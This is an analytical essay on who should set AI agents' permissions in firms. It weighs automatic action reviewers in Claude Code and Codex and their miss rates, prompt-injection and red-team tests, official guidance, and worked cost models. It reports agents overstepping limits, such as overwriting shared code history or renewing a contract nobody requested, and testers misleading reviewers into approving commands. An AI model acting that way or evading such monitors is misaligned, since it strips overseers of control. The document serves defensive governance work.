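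The original design has two stages. In the first, the model gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reviews the same information again in the second stage, this time reasoning before it decides. If the reviewer still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer method. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In an automated run with nobody to ask, the blocked action doesn't happen.

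### How often it is wrong

Anthropic tested both stages in early 2026 on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Number of actions | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages | Errors after both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees' agents | 10,000 | Blocked a harmless action | 8.5% | 0.4% | About 40 |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Missed a dangerous action | 6.6% | 17% | About 9 |
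| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Missed a dangerous action | 1.8% | 5.7% | 57 |

The second stage makes auto mode far less annoying by cutting false alarms from about 850 to 40. But it overturns some correct decisions to block actions, so more dangerous actions get through. Anthropic could have chosen a safer reviewer that interrupted more often. Its choice seems reasonable for programmers who would otherwise turn off permission requests, but a finance department might prefer the stricter reviewer.

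The 17% figure is the most relevant to everyday use because it comes from real mistakes by agents, but it is also the least certain because it is based on about nine misses out of 52. If the 52 were a random sample of such actions, the 95% interval for the true rate would be about 9% to 30%. The interval for the artificial leaks is narrower, about 4% to 7%, because there were 1,000 of them.

The 17% is even less certain because the sample wasn't random. Anthropic collected the actions from sessions in which an employee had refused them or somebody had flagged them later. The sample therefore excluded dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which the reviewer might also find harder to catch.

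Suppose the reviewer judges 10,000 actions, ten of which are dangerous. At these rates, it would stop about eight of the ten and block about 40 harmless actions, so five out of every six blocks would be false alarms. If the firm sent every block to an employee, she would soon learn that most were mistakes and might start approving the blocked actions without checking them. This is a good reason to let the agent try a safer method before the firm asks her.

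In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Office requests are often ambiguous too. "Sort out the Northgate invoice" could mean querying the price, paying the bill or correcting the record, and only the employee who asked knows which she meant.

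The early tests used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reviewer, but the default is now Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to attack auto mode with artificial examples, and then improved it. Across all of Apollo's attacks, the share that the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7%. On a set that Anthropic never saw, the improved reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, so it hadn't just learned to recognise particular examples. Apollo designed its attacks to find weaknesses, so these results don't measure how often the reviewer now misses real overreaching actions.

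Another test, paid for by Anthropic, shows how hard it can be to isolate a reviewer's contribution. Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each on several agents. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no reviewer, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attempts succeeded in Codex's unrestricted mode and 5.83% with automatic review. The reviewer and the other restrictions in the automatic review mode evidently prevented many attacks. OpenAI updated its reviewer soon after the test.

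*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenAI's own figures for this reviewer. In an illustrative 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer judged the other 720 and rejected seven. The agent found a safer method for four of those and asked the user about the other three. With manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests.

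Codex's reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial actions that went too far, but we can't compare this with auto mode's 83% on real ones because the test sets differed. Trębacz and colleagues also say that testers had misled the reviewer into approving commands, and that the reviewer should not count as a guarantee of security. The sandbox limits 93% of the actions without anyone judging them, so the reviewer's mistakes can affect only the other 7%.

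### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions from May and June 2026 is better evidence on whether auto mode leads to less harm in real use, which tests on prepared examples don't show. A model rated the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and separately rated how explicitly the user had requested the harmful action. A harm score of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a company's live database. Harm that scored 7 or higher and that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

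This is encouraging, and the gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested. It also fits the results from the paid testers. In the sessions with manual approval, users had presumably approved most of the harmful actions, even though they hadn't asked for them.

But these are percentages of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Serious unrequested harm would then occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, and auto mode would look slightly worse. Anthropic doesn't report what share of each kind of session it flagged, so we can't rule this out. Auto mode sessions may also run longer, which gives the agent more time to do useful work and to cause harm.

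The comparison has other weaknesses. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and it doesn't say how many sessions there were. The model that graded the harm could have made different mistakes about the two kinds of session. Because users chose their own mode, a better study would randomly assign willing users to a mode and count the harm across all their sessions.

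### Somebody still writes the reviewer's rules

An automatic reviewer takes over individual decisions, but people still have to decide what it should block. Anthropic wrote the instructions that auto mode's reviewer uses to interpret actions and judge whether the user agreed to them, and these are the same for every customer. It also wrote a long list of default rules for blocking actions such as sending sensitive data outside the organisation and putting new software into live use. Administrators and developers can add their own rules in ordinary language.

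By default, the automatic reviewer trusts only the folder the agent is working in and the project's existing online copies. Somebody has to list the other services that belong to the firm. Without that list, the reviewer may block an upload to the firm's own storage, but a list that is too broad may let data go to a service that shouldn't have it.

| Rule | Who can write it | What can overcome it |
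|---|---|---|
| Deny rule in managed settings | Administrators | Nothing in the developer's own settings or messages |
| Hard block | Anthropic, administrators and developers | No request to the agent and no exception within auto mode |
| Soft block | Anthropic, administrators and developers | An exception, or a message from the user that specifically describes the action |
| Exception to a soft block | Anthropic, administrators and developers | A hard block or a deny rule |

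Soft blocks leave much of the authority with the user. A developer can't remove an administrator's soft block, but she can override it by adding an exception or telling the agent exactly what she wants. This is useful when she has information the reviewer lacks. But an administrator who wrote "don't send customer records to outside services" as a soft block might think he had set a central limit, when he had only set a default that developers can override. To set a central limit, he would need a hard block, or a deny rule if the limit must also apply outside auto mode.

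Codex divides the work similarly. Administrators can require automatic review, or let users choose between that and manual approval. They can also replace the part of the reviewer's policy that describes the company, such as which destinations the company trusts. Their version overrides a user's. OpenAI controls the reviewer's basic instructions.

The vendor therefore decides much on the firm's behalf. It picks the model, writes the standard rules and chooses how many missed dangerous actions to accept in return for fewer interruptions. It can change any of these in an update. A firm could keep a small set of its own test cases, such as an email that reveals one supplier's prices to another, and rerun them after each update.

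### What users can see, change and revoke

Employees can use their discretion well only if they know which permissions an agent has and can revoke them. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed systems, mostly from academic papers, that let individual users set an agent's permissions, and compared them with the five commercial agents they tested.

They found that many of the proposals save users effort by giving them less to decide. Five of the 21 systems predict the rules from the user's request or other context and don't let her state them. Six let her write rules in ordinary language, which is easier than writing code, but a model often has to translate them and may get her meaning wrong. Twelve enforce their rules with ordinary software or the user's own decisions rather than a model's judgement. None of the 21 combined low effort for the user with precisely defined rules and this kind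 of predictable enforcement.

Only six of the proposals clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Progent and AC4A, which check a call's arguments and the records it touches, are among the six. Two other proposals learn from users' decisions but don't let them reverse what the system has learned. If the finance employee once let such a system share an invoice with an auditor, it might keep sharing invoices after the audit ended.

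The commercial agents were better at letting people change their minds, but mostly made users choose between constant requests and an automatic reviewer that users could barely control. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked users to approve every action that a permission covered, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve anything in advance. In Cowork, a new session started without the permissions from earlier ones, but an old session kept its permissions when reopened. If an employee let the agent delete files in March and reopened that session in June, the agent could still delete files.

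Claude Code, which wasn't among the five, is more open about its rules. Its permissions screen lists each rule and the file it came from, and shows administrators' entries for the reviewer as read-only. Another screen lists the actions the reviewer recently blocked, and the user can let the agent retry them. A developer can therefore usually tell whether a rule came from her firm, her project or her own earlier decision, which makes it easier to ask the right person to change it.

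The survey covers only two companies' products, as they were in May and June 2026, and vendors change them often. It also covers protecting users more than protecting the organisations they work for. Only one of the 21 proposals addressed malicious users in a shared system, and nearly all assumed that the vendor was trustworthy. A firm has to plan for an employee who deliberately grants an agent too much access, and for one who leaves without revoking the permissions they granted. In both cases, an administrator needs to be able to see and cancel those permissions.

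## Which decisions belong to whom, tested on four cases

Even if administrators can cancel every bad permission, the firm is better off if the right person decides before anything leaks. Administrators and employees both have good arguments for being that person, but each argument has exceptions, which matter more for some actions than for others.

### The case for administrators

One argument for central decisions is that the losses fall on the whole organisation. If the finance employee lets an agent read the entire ledger, she may save half an hour, while the firm and its suppliers bear most of the risk. She therefore has a reason to allow more than the firm would want. But an administrator has a reason to refuse too much. He may be blamed for approving a tool that leaks data, but probably not for the 200 hours of work the finance department loses when he refuses. Both problems support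 giving the decision to someone who answers for both kinds of loss, such as the head of finance.

Administrators can also see across users, so they may notice that 30 people have connected the same agent, or that two tools that are harmless alone would be dangerous together. But they see only what their systems record. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two of the agency's identity specialists, warns that agents running on employees' own machines are hard to register centrally. It adds that people commonly share their own passwords and keys with agents, which can make an agent's actions look like the employee's. Even a complete log of what an agent did may not show why anyone wanted it done.

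Finally, somebody has to be accountable. A customer whose data has leaked won't be satisfied to hear that an agent did it, and OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) holds the person or organisation that deployed an agent responsible for the outcome. But people can be accountable for decisions they don't make themselves. The head of finance answers for payments that clerks enter, because she sets their limits and checks their work. Central approval can make it less clear who is responsible, if an employee says the IT department approved the tool and IT says the employee misused it.

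### The case for the employee

The finance employee knows the task better than any administrator. She knows which suppliers are late and which prices look odd, but she may not know what the agent will do to finish the task. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that finds a document-signing subscription about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The firm may allow both the vendor and the amount, but renewing the subscription means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. The employee may not know who at the firm can sign contracts.

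Her needs also change from hour to hour, and a list that administrators review every month can't keep up. That is a good reason to make decisions quickly, but it doesn't show that she should make them. Many of the changes are predictable. She may write to a different supplier every hour, but the firm can decide once that agents may query invoices with any supplier at its recorded address.

The remaining argument is that refusals push work out of sight. Many employees do get around restrictions, but a refusal makes the firm less safe only if enough of them switch to something sufficiently riskier. That number can be calculated.

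### Knowledge and incentives

*Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure* (Jensen and Meckling, 1992) analyses who should make decisions in an organisation. It calls knowledge "general" if it is easy to pass on, like a price, and "specific" if it is hard to pass on, like an operator's familiarity with the quirks of one machine. An organisation can pass knowledge to the person making a decision, or let someone who already has the knowledge decide.

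In their model, moving a decision down the hierarchy reduces mistakes due to poor information but increases the losses from people pursuing their own goals. The best level for the decision is the one where moving it down another step would lose as much through misaligned incentives as it would save through better information. Even at that level, the organisation will make some mistakes of both kinds.

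Suppose a firm has to decide which supplier accounts its agents may read. Mistakes from poor information would cost $90,000 a year if the chief executive decided, $30,000 if the head of finance did, and $10,000 if each employee did. Losses from misaligned incentives would be zero, $20,000 and $80,000 respectively. The totals are $90,000, $50,000 and $90,000, so the head of finance should decide.

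The IT department has no obvious place in this model, because Jensen and Meckling consider only how far down a decision should go, not who should make it at each level. An IT administrator may be no closer to the chief executive than the head of finance is, and probably knows less about suppliers. Giving him the decision could lose information without improving incentives much. But he has specific knowledge of other things, such as whether a vendor protects its credentials properly. So when someone asks to connect an agent to the ledger, the firm should let the administrator decide the question about the vendor and the head of finance decide the question about the data.

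Some facts are easy to pass on only once somebody knows they matter. The employee could tell an administrator in ten seconds that a supplier changed its name last month. But an administrator writing a policy in January doesn't know which facts will matter in June, so he would have to learn far more about suppliers than he would ever use. When Jensen and Meckling assess how hard knowledge is to transfer, they count everything he would have to learn, not just the one fact that turns out to be useful. This is a good reason to ask a person at the moment of action when an unusual fact could change the answer, and to rely on a rule when it couldn't.

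They are sceptical of fixed prohibitions, which rule out good actions along with bad ones. They think prohibitions work well if the rule-maker has the relevant knowledge, or if the prohibited action is almost never in the organisation's interest, as with theft. They also separate the right to propose and carry out an action from the right to approve and monitor it. This lets an employee keep the part of a decision that requires knowledge of the task, while someone else takes the part where her incentives are weakest.

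Better technology could move decisions towards headquarters or away from it. Jensen and Meckling describe how Mrs. Fields' Cookies used detailed information from its shops to direct them from headquarters, even hour by hour. The retailer J.C. Penney used satellite television to show goods to its store managers, who then chose stock to suit local tastes. Similarly, a firm could use agents' logs to help administrators make more decisions, or to let employees make more because administrators can check those decisions afterwards.

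This is a theory about organisations in general, and nobody appears to have measured either kind of cost for agents' permissions. It is more useful for working out whom to ask about a decision than for calculating the answer.

### What it costs to ask people

Asking employees to approve an agent's actions takes up their time even when nothing is wrong. Herley (2009) argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that people who ignore security advice are often acting rationally, because following it would burden them more than the attacks do. If an attack hits 1% of people each year and each victim spends ten hours clearing up, the average loss is six minutes per person per year. Advice that takes each person more than about one second a day would then waste more time than it could save. Herley estimated that if people spent a minute a day checking web addresses for fraud, that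 time would be worth about 100 times the total losses from that kind of fraud.

The same arithmetic applies to agents. An employee who answers 50 requests a day, at ten seconds each, spends about 31 hours on them over 220 working days. At $40 an hour, that costs roughly $1,200 per person, or $2.4 million for a firm of 2,000. If employees stop 13.6% of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's paid testers did, the requests are worth their cost only if those actions would otherwise cause about $18 million of damage a year. With one request a day, that threshold falls to $360,000, even if people read the rarer requests no more carefully.

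Herley's conclusion applies less strongly to employees than to the bank customers he mostly discussed. Banks usually refunded those customers, so customers who took care were largely protecting the bank. A firm pays for both its employees' time and the damage, so it can reasonably ask them to take more care than they would choose to. Herley also treats current losses as the most that advice could save, but some people already follow the advice, and losses might be higher if they stopped. His argument is still a good reason for a firm to count the cost of each approval it requires.

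### When blocking leads to more incidents

Suppose 1,000 employees would use an agent if the firm permitted it. Let P be the rate of incidents per user-month (one person using the agent for one month) under permitted use, and let U be the rate for unmonitored tools. If the firm blocks the agent, a share b of these employees turn to unmonitored tools and the rest do without. We can then compare the number of incidents each month:

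- If the firm permits the agent, it expects 1,000 × P incidents.
- If the firm blocks the agent, it expects 1,000 × b × U incidents.

Blocking therefore reduces incidents only if b × U is less than P, that is, if b is less than P / U.

As an invented example, suppose a firm has 1,000 employees, and that permitted use of the agent causes two incidents per 1,000 user-months while unmonitored use causes eight. If the firm permits the agent, it expects two incidents a month. If it blocks the agent and 10% of employees turn to unmonitored tools, it expects 0.8. If 40% do, it expects 3.2. Blocking reduces incidents only if fewer than 25% of employees turn to unmonitored tools.

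The result depends on how much safer permitted use is. If approval only changes the name on a list, P equals U and blocking reduces incidents as long as anybody complies. People who say that blocking backfires therefore have to believe that permitted use is much safer, which will usually be true only if somebody limits or monitors it. Their argument supports permission under central supervision more than leaving employees to decide alone.

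Some people, say 10%, will use unmonitored tools even if the firm offers a permitted one. Permitting the agent then leads to 2.6 incidents a month, because 900 people have the lower rate and 100 have the higher one. Blocking is safer if fewer than 32.5% of people use unmonitored tools when the agent is blocked, so accounting for habitual rule-breakers somewhat strengthens the case for blocking.

The firm can also permit the agent within limits. Suppose central limits halve the incident rate for permitted use to one per 1,000 user-months, but annoy 5% of users into switching to unmonitored tools. The firm then expects 1.35 incidents a month, fewer than with unrestricted permission. Blocking would be safer only if fewer than about 17% of employees got around it.

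Nobody has published reliable values for P, U or b. IBM's surveys can't supply these values because they covered only organisations that had suffered a breach. A firm could estimate b through an anonymous survey of what employees did after a refusal, but it would struggle to count incidents on tools it can't see.

### Adding the value of lost work

Counting only incidents leaves out the value of work that doesn't get done. Let V be the agent's monthly value to each user, and L the average cost of an incident. If people who turn to unmonitored tools get the same work done, blocking the agent costs (1 − b) × V per employee in lost work, plus b × U × L in incidents. Permitting it costs P × L per employee.

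Suppose an incident costs $50,000. At the same invented rates, incidents cost $100 per person per month with permitted use and $400 with unmonitored use. If the agent saves each person an hour a month, worth $40, blocking it is cheaper than permitting it when b, the share of people who turn to unmonitored tools, is below (100 − 40) ÷ (400 − 40), or 16.7%. If 10% do, blocking costs $76 per person in incidents and lost time, compared with $100 for permitting the agent. If 20% do, blocking costs $112.

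| Value of the agent per person per month | Cost of an incident | Blocking is cheaper if the share using unmonitored tools is below |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | Any amount | 25% |
| $40 | $50,000 | 16.7% |
| $80 | $50,000 | 6.3% |
| $100 or more | $50,000 | Never cheaper |
| $100 | $500,000 | 23.1% |

If an agent is worth more to each user than its incidents cost, blocking it can't save money, even if everyone obeys the ban. If incidents are expensive enough, the value of lost work hardly affects whether blocking saves money. A firm should therefore make separate calculations for an agent that reads calendars and one that can delete a customer database. These calculations use averages, so a firm that couldn't survive one large loss should be more cautious than they suggest.

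### What governments and OpenAI recommend

Official guidance is clearer about which controls to use than about who should use them. The fullest guidance is the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom and released on May 1, according to CISA (2026). It recommends restricting agents to an approved list of tools and versions, and checking every request at a "centralised policy decision point", which is software that applies a policy someone still has to write.

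The agencies say that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs a person's approval. But the designer could be the vendor, and the operator could be the IT or finance department. The agencies also tell organisations to define who owns the risk, without suggesting who that should be. They don't say which permissions, if any, an ordinary employee may grant.

NIST is still working on the question. In their concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked how to handle an agent acting on someone's behalf, how to tie a person's approval to that person's identity, and how to tell whether a user may see an answer an agent has assembled from several sources. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to the announcement of a November 2026 talk by Galluzzo, one of its authors. NIST's project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, summarises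 the comments and invites more. NIST plans to produce a practice guide but hasn't yet published one.

A separate NIST inquiry covered agent security more broadly. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, report wide agreement that established security principles still apply but need adapting. Wallsten, in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, lists the most common requests in the responses, including narrow credentials, a layer of software that enforces fixed rules, and human oversight that depends on the risk. An organisation that adopted these controls would still have to choose who sets the rules.

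OpenAI's guide for heads of security makes each organisation responsible for deciding who may use an agent, what the agent may reach and when it needs approval. Under the guide, each deployment should have an "accountable owner", and an "appropriate owner" should review any new action a tool gains in an update. OpenAI mostly leaves open whether these owners belong to IT, security or the department that uses the agent.

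The advice conflicts in places. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, while OpenAI discusses agents that process invoices and read customer records, with controls on their most serious actions. OpenAI sells agents, so it has an interest in wider use, but the agencies' rule would exclude much of the work that firms want agents to do. The agencies also recommend human approval for high-impact actions, probably as a safeguard in case an agent given low-risk work does something riskier.

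They differ more sharply over how often to ask people. The agencies list "network egress" (data leaving the organisation's network) among the actions that may need a person's approval. If the finance employee's firm applied this to every email, an agent that wrote to 60 suppliers a week would need 60 approvals. NIST's specialists warn that relying heavily on approvals creates a severe risk of "consent fatigue", where people click "allow" just to keep the work moving. They point to "flight plans", which let a person approve a series of actions together. This could help, since Claude Code users rejected plans far more often than single commands, but the plan would have to specify the recipients and the data.

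OpenAI also warns that controls that make legitimate work difficult can push people towards less governed tools. It recommends telling operators which limit blocked a task and what evidence would justify an exception. The joint guidance says much less about employees who find the official route too slow.

### Four cases

The table shows one way to divide the four decisions. In each case, somebody sets a limit in advance and the employee has some choice within it. In every case except reading a calendar, some actions also need a particular person's approval.

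| Action | Limit set in advance | What the employee decides | Who approves a single action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read one's own calendar | Administrators approve the agent and restrict it to reading the user's own calendar | Whether to connect it, and when to disconnect it | Nobody |
| Send customer data to an outside service | The head of customer records chooses the services and types of data, and administrators block the rest | Which records to send for an approved purpose | The head of customer records, for a new purpose or a large batch |
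| Add a new tool needed today | Administrators provide an isolated place to run it | Whether to use it there until the end of the day | An administrator on call, if it needs credentials or network access |
| Delete production records | Administrators withhold the power to delete permanently | Which records to propose for deletion | The records' owner, who can't be the person asking |

### Reading one's own calendar

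An administrator who reviewed every request to let an agent read a calendar would learn little that the employee didn't already know. At ten minutes per review and one request per employee, a firm of 2,000 people would spend about 333 hours on reviews, and some employees would probably connect a personal account while they waited. The employee's specific knowledge and the burden of review both favour letting the employee decide.

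But her calendar contains other people's information. An entry might reveal that a colleague faces redundancy or that the firm is negotiating to buy a competitor. The employee also can't easily check that the agent reads only her calendar. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners give the example of a calendar bot with access to everyone's meetings, not just the user's. Administrators can prevent this more easily, and can do so once for the whole firm.

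The permission should cover reading only. Outsiders can send invitations with hidden instructions, so an agent that could also send email could be made to leak the calendar. Managing a calendar, which Booth and colleagues list among the everyday tasks that NIST might study, also includes sending and changing invitations. An employee who wants the agent to do this should need a separate permission, with central limits on whom the agent can contact.

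### Sending customer data to an outside service

Suppose a sales employee wants her agent to send 5,000 customer records to a service that corrects postal addresses. She knows why she needs the corrections, but she probably doesn't know whether the firm's contracts allow it to share the data, or how long the service will keep a copy. She also shouldn't make this decision alone because the customers would suffer most if something went wrong, which gives her only a weak incentive to be careful.

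An IT administrator can assess the service's security, but he may not realise that correcting an address doesn't require a customer's phone number or purchase history. The head of customer records, advised by the firm's lawyers, is better placed to decide what the service may receive. Administrators can then block other destinations and remove the unnecessary columns automatically. Within those limits, the employee can send the records she needs without asking each time.

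OpenAI describes an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies for a person to approve. Approval can stop a bad reply, but it can't undo the agent's reading of sensitive records or prevent a leak through another route the agent is allowed to use. Before the agent starts, the firm should therefore limit its access to the records and columns it needs.

An employee who can read the records could still paste them into a website, so the firm should offer an approved address service. It could also stop employees from exporting thousands of records at once, so anyone who got around the rule could expose only a few. In the break-even calculation, the approved service lowers b, and the export limit lowers the cost of incidents on unmonitored tools. Both make it safer to block other services.

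### Adding a tool that somebody needs today

At noon, a client sends an analyst a file in an obsolete format that only an unfamiliar tool can open, and wants an answer by five. If administrators take a week to review a tool, the analyst will either miss the deadline or run the tool where they can't see it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend regularly verifying the tools on the approved list, but they don't describe how to add one urgently.

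The analyst knows how urgent the work is, but she can't tell whether the tool is malicious. Suppose meeting the deadline is worth $1,000, and there is one chance in 1,000 that the tool will steal everything the agent can reach. If that would cost $2 million, the expected loss is $2,000, so she shouldn't run it. If she runs it on a copy of the one file, without network access or credentials, the worst loss might be $20,000. The expected loss is then $20, so she should go ahead.

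The analyst doesn't need to judge the tool well if the firm has already limited the harm it can do. OpenAI suggests asking about an agent's "maximum completed effect", or the most serious outcome it can produce before somebody else has to decide. In an isolated environment, that might be a badly converted file, which the analyst would probably notice. She can therefore choose the tool for one day, and administrators can decide later whether to add it to the list.

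If the tool needs network access or a credential, an on-call administrator should decide within a time limit set by the firm. Any permission should expire that evening. OpenAI points out that stopping an agent may leave its credentials valid, while revoking a credential may not stop work already under way, so the firm has to do both. If nobody can review the tool in time, the analyst will have to miss the deadline, which is the right result if the tool could reach the whole customer database.

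### Deleting production records

Production records are records in a live system that the business depends on. Suppose a developer asks an agent to remove duplicate customers from the main database. She may know which records are duplicates, but a small mistake in her instructions could delete thousands of genuine records. Asking her to confirm her own request would be weak protection, because in Yan's study about a third of the people who had to approve every action let an assistant permanently delete an old timesheet.

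A central ban on permanent deletion makes sense because an agent rarely needs to delete records permanently right away. The firm also controls the credential for the live database, as it does for the ledger, which makes blocking easier to enforce than in the other cases and puts b close to zero.

The agent can still list the apparent duplicates and explain why they match. Ordinary software can then hide them from users while keeping a copy for 30 days, so the records' owner can check the total and a random sample before any are permanently deleted. If the agent estimated 400 duplicates but marked 40,000, even a quick check should be enough for the owner to stop the deletion.

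Anyone who approves an agent's deletion of records needs the authority to delete those records themselves. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a malicious insider who asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". He isn't in the privileged IT group, but the agent can write to the whole file system, so it deletes the logs for him. If the agent had asked him to approve the deletion, he would have said yes. The agencies recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it, and isolating agents so that they can't write to logs at all.
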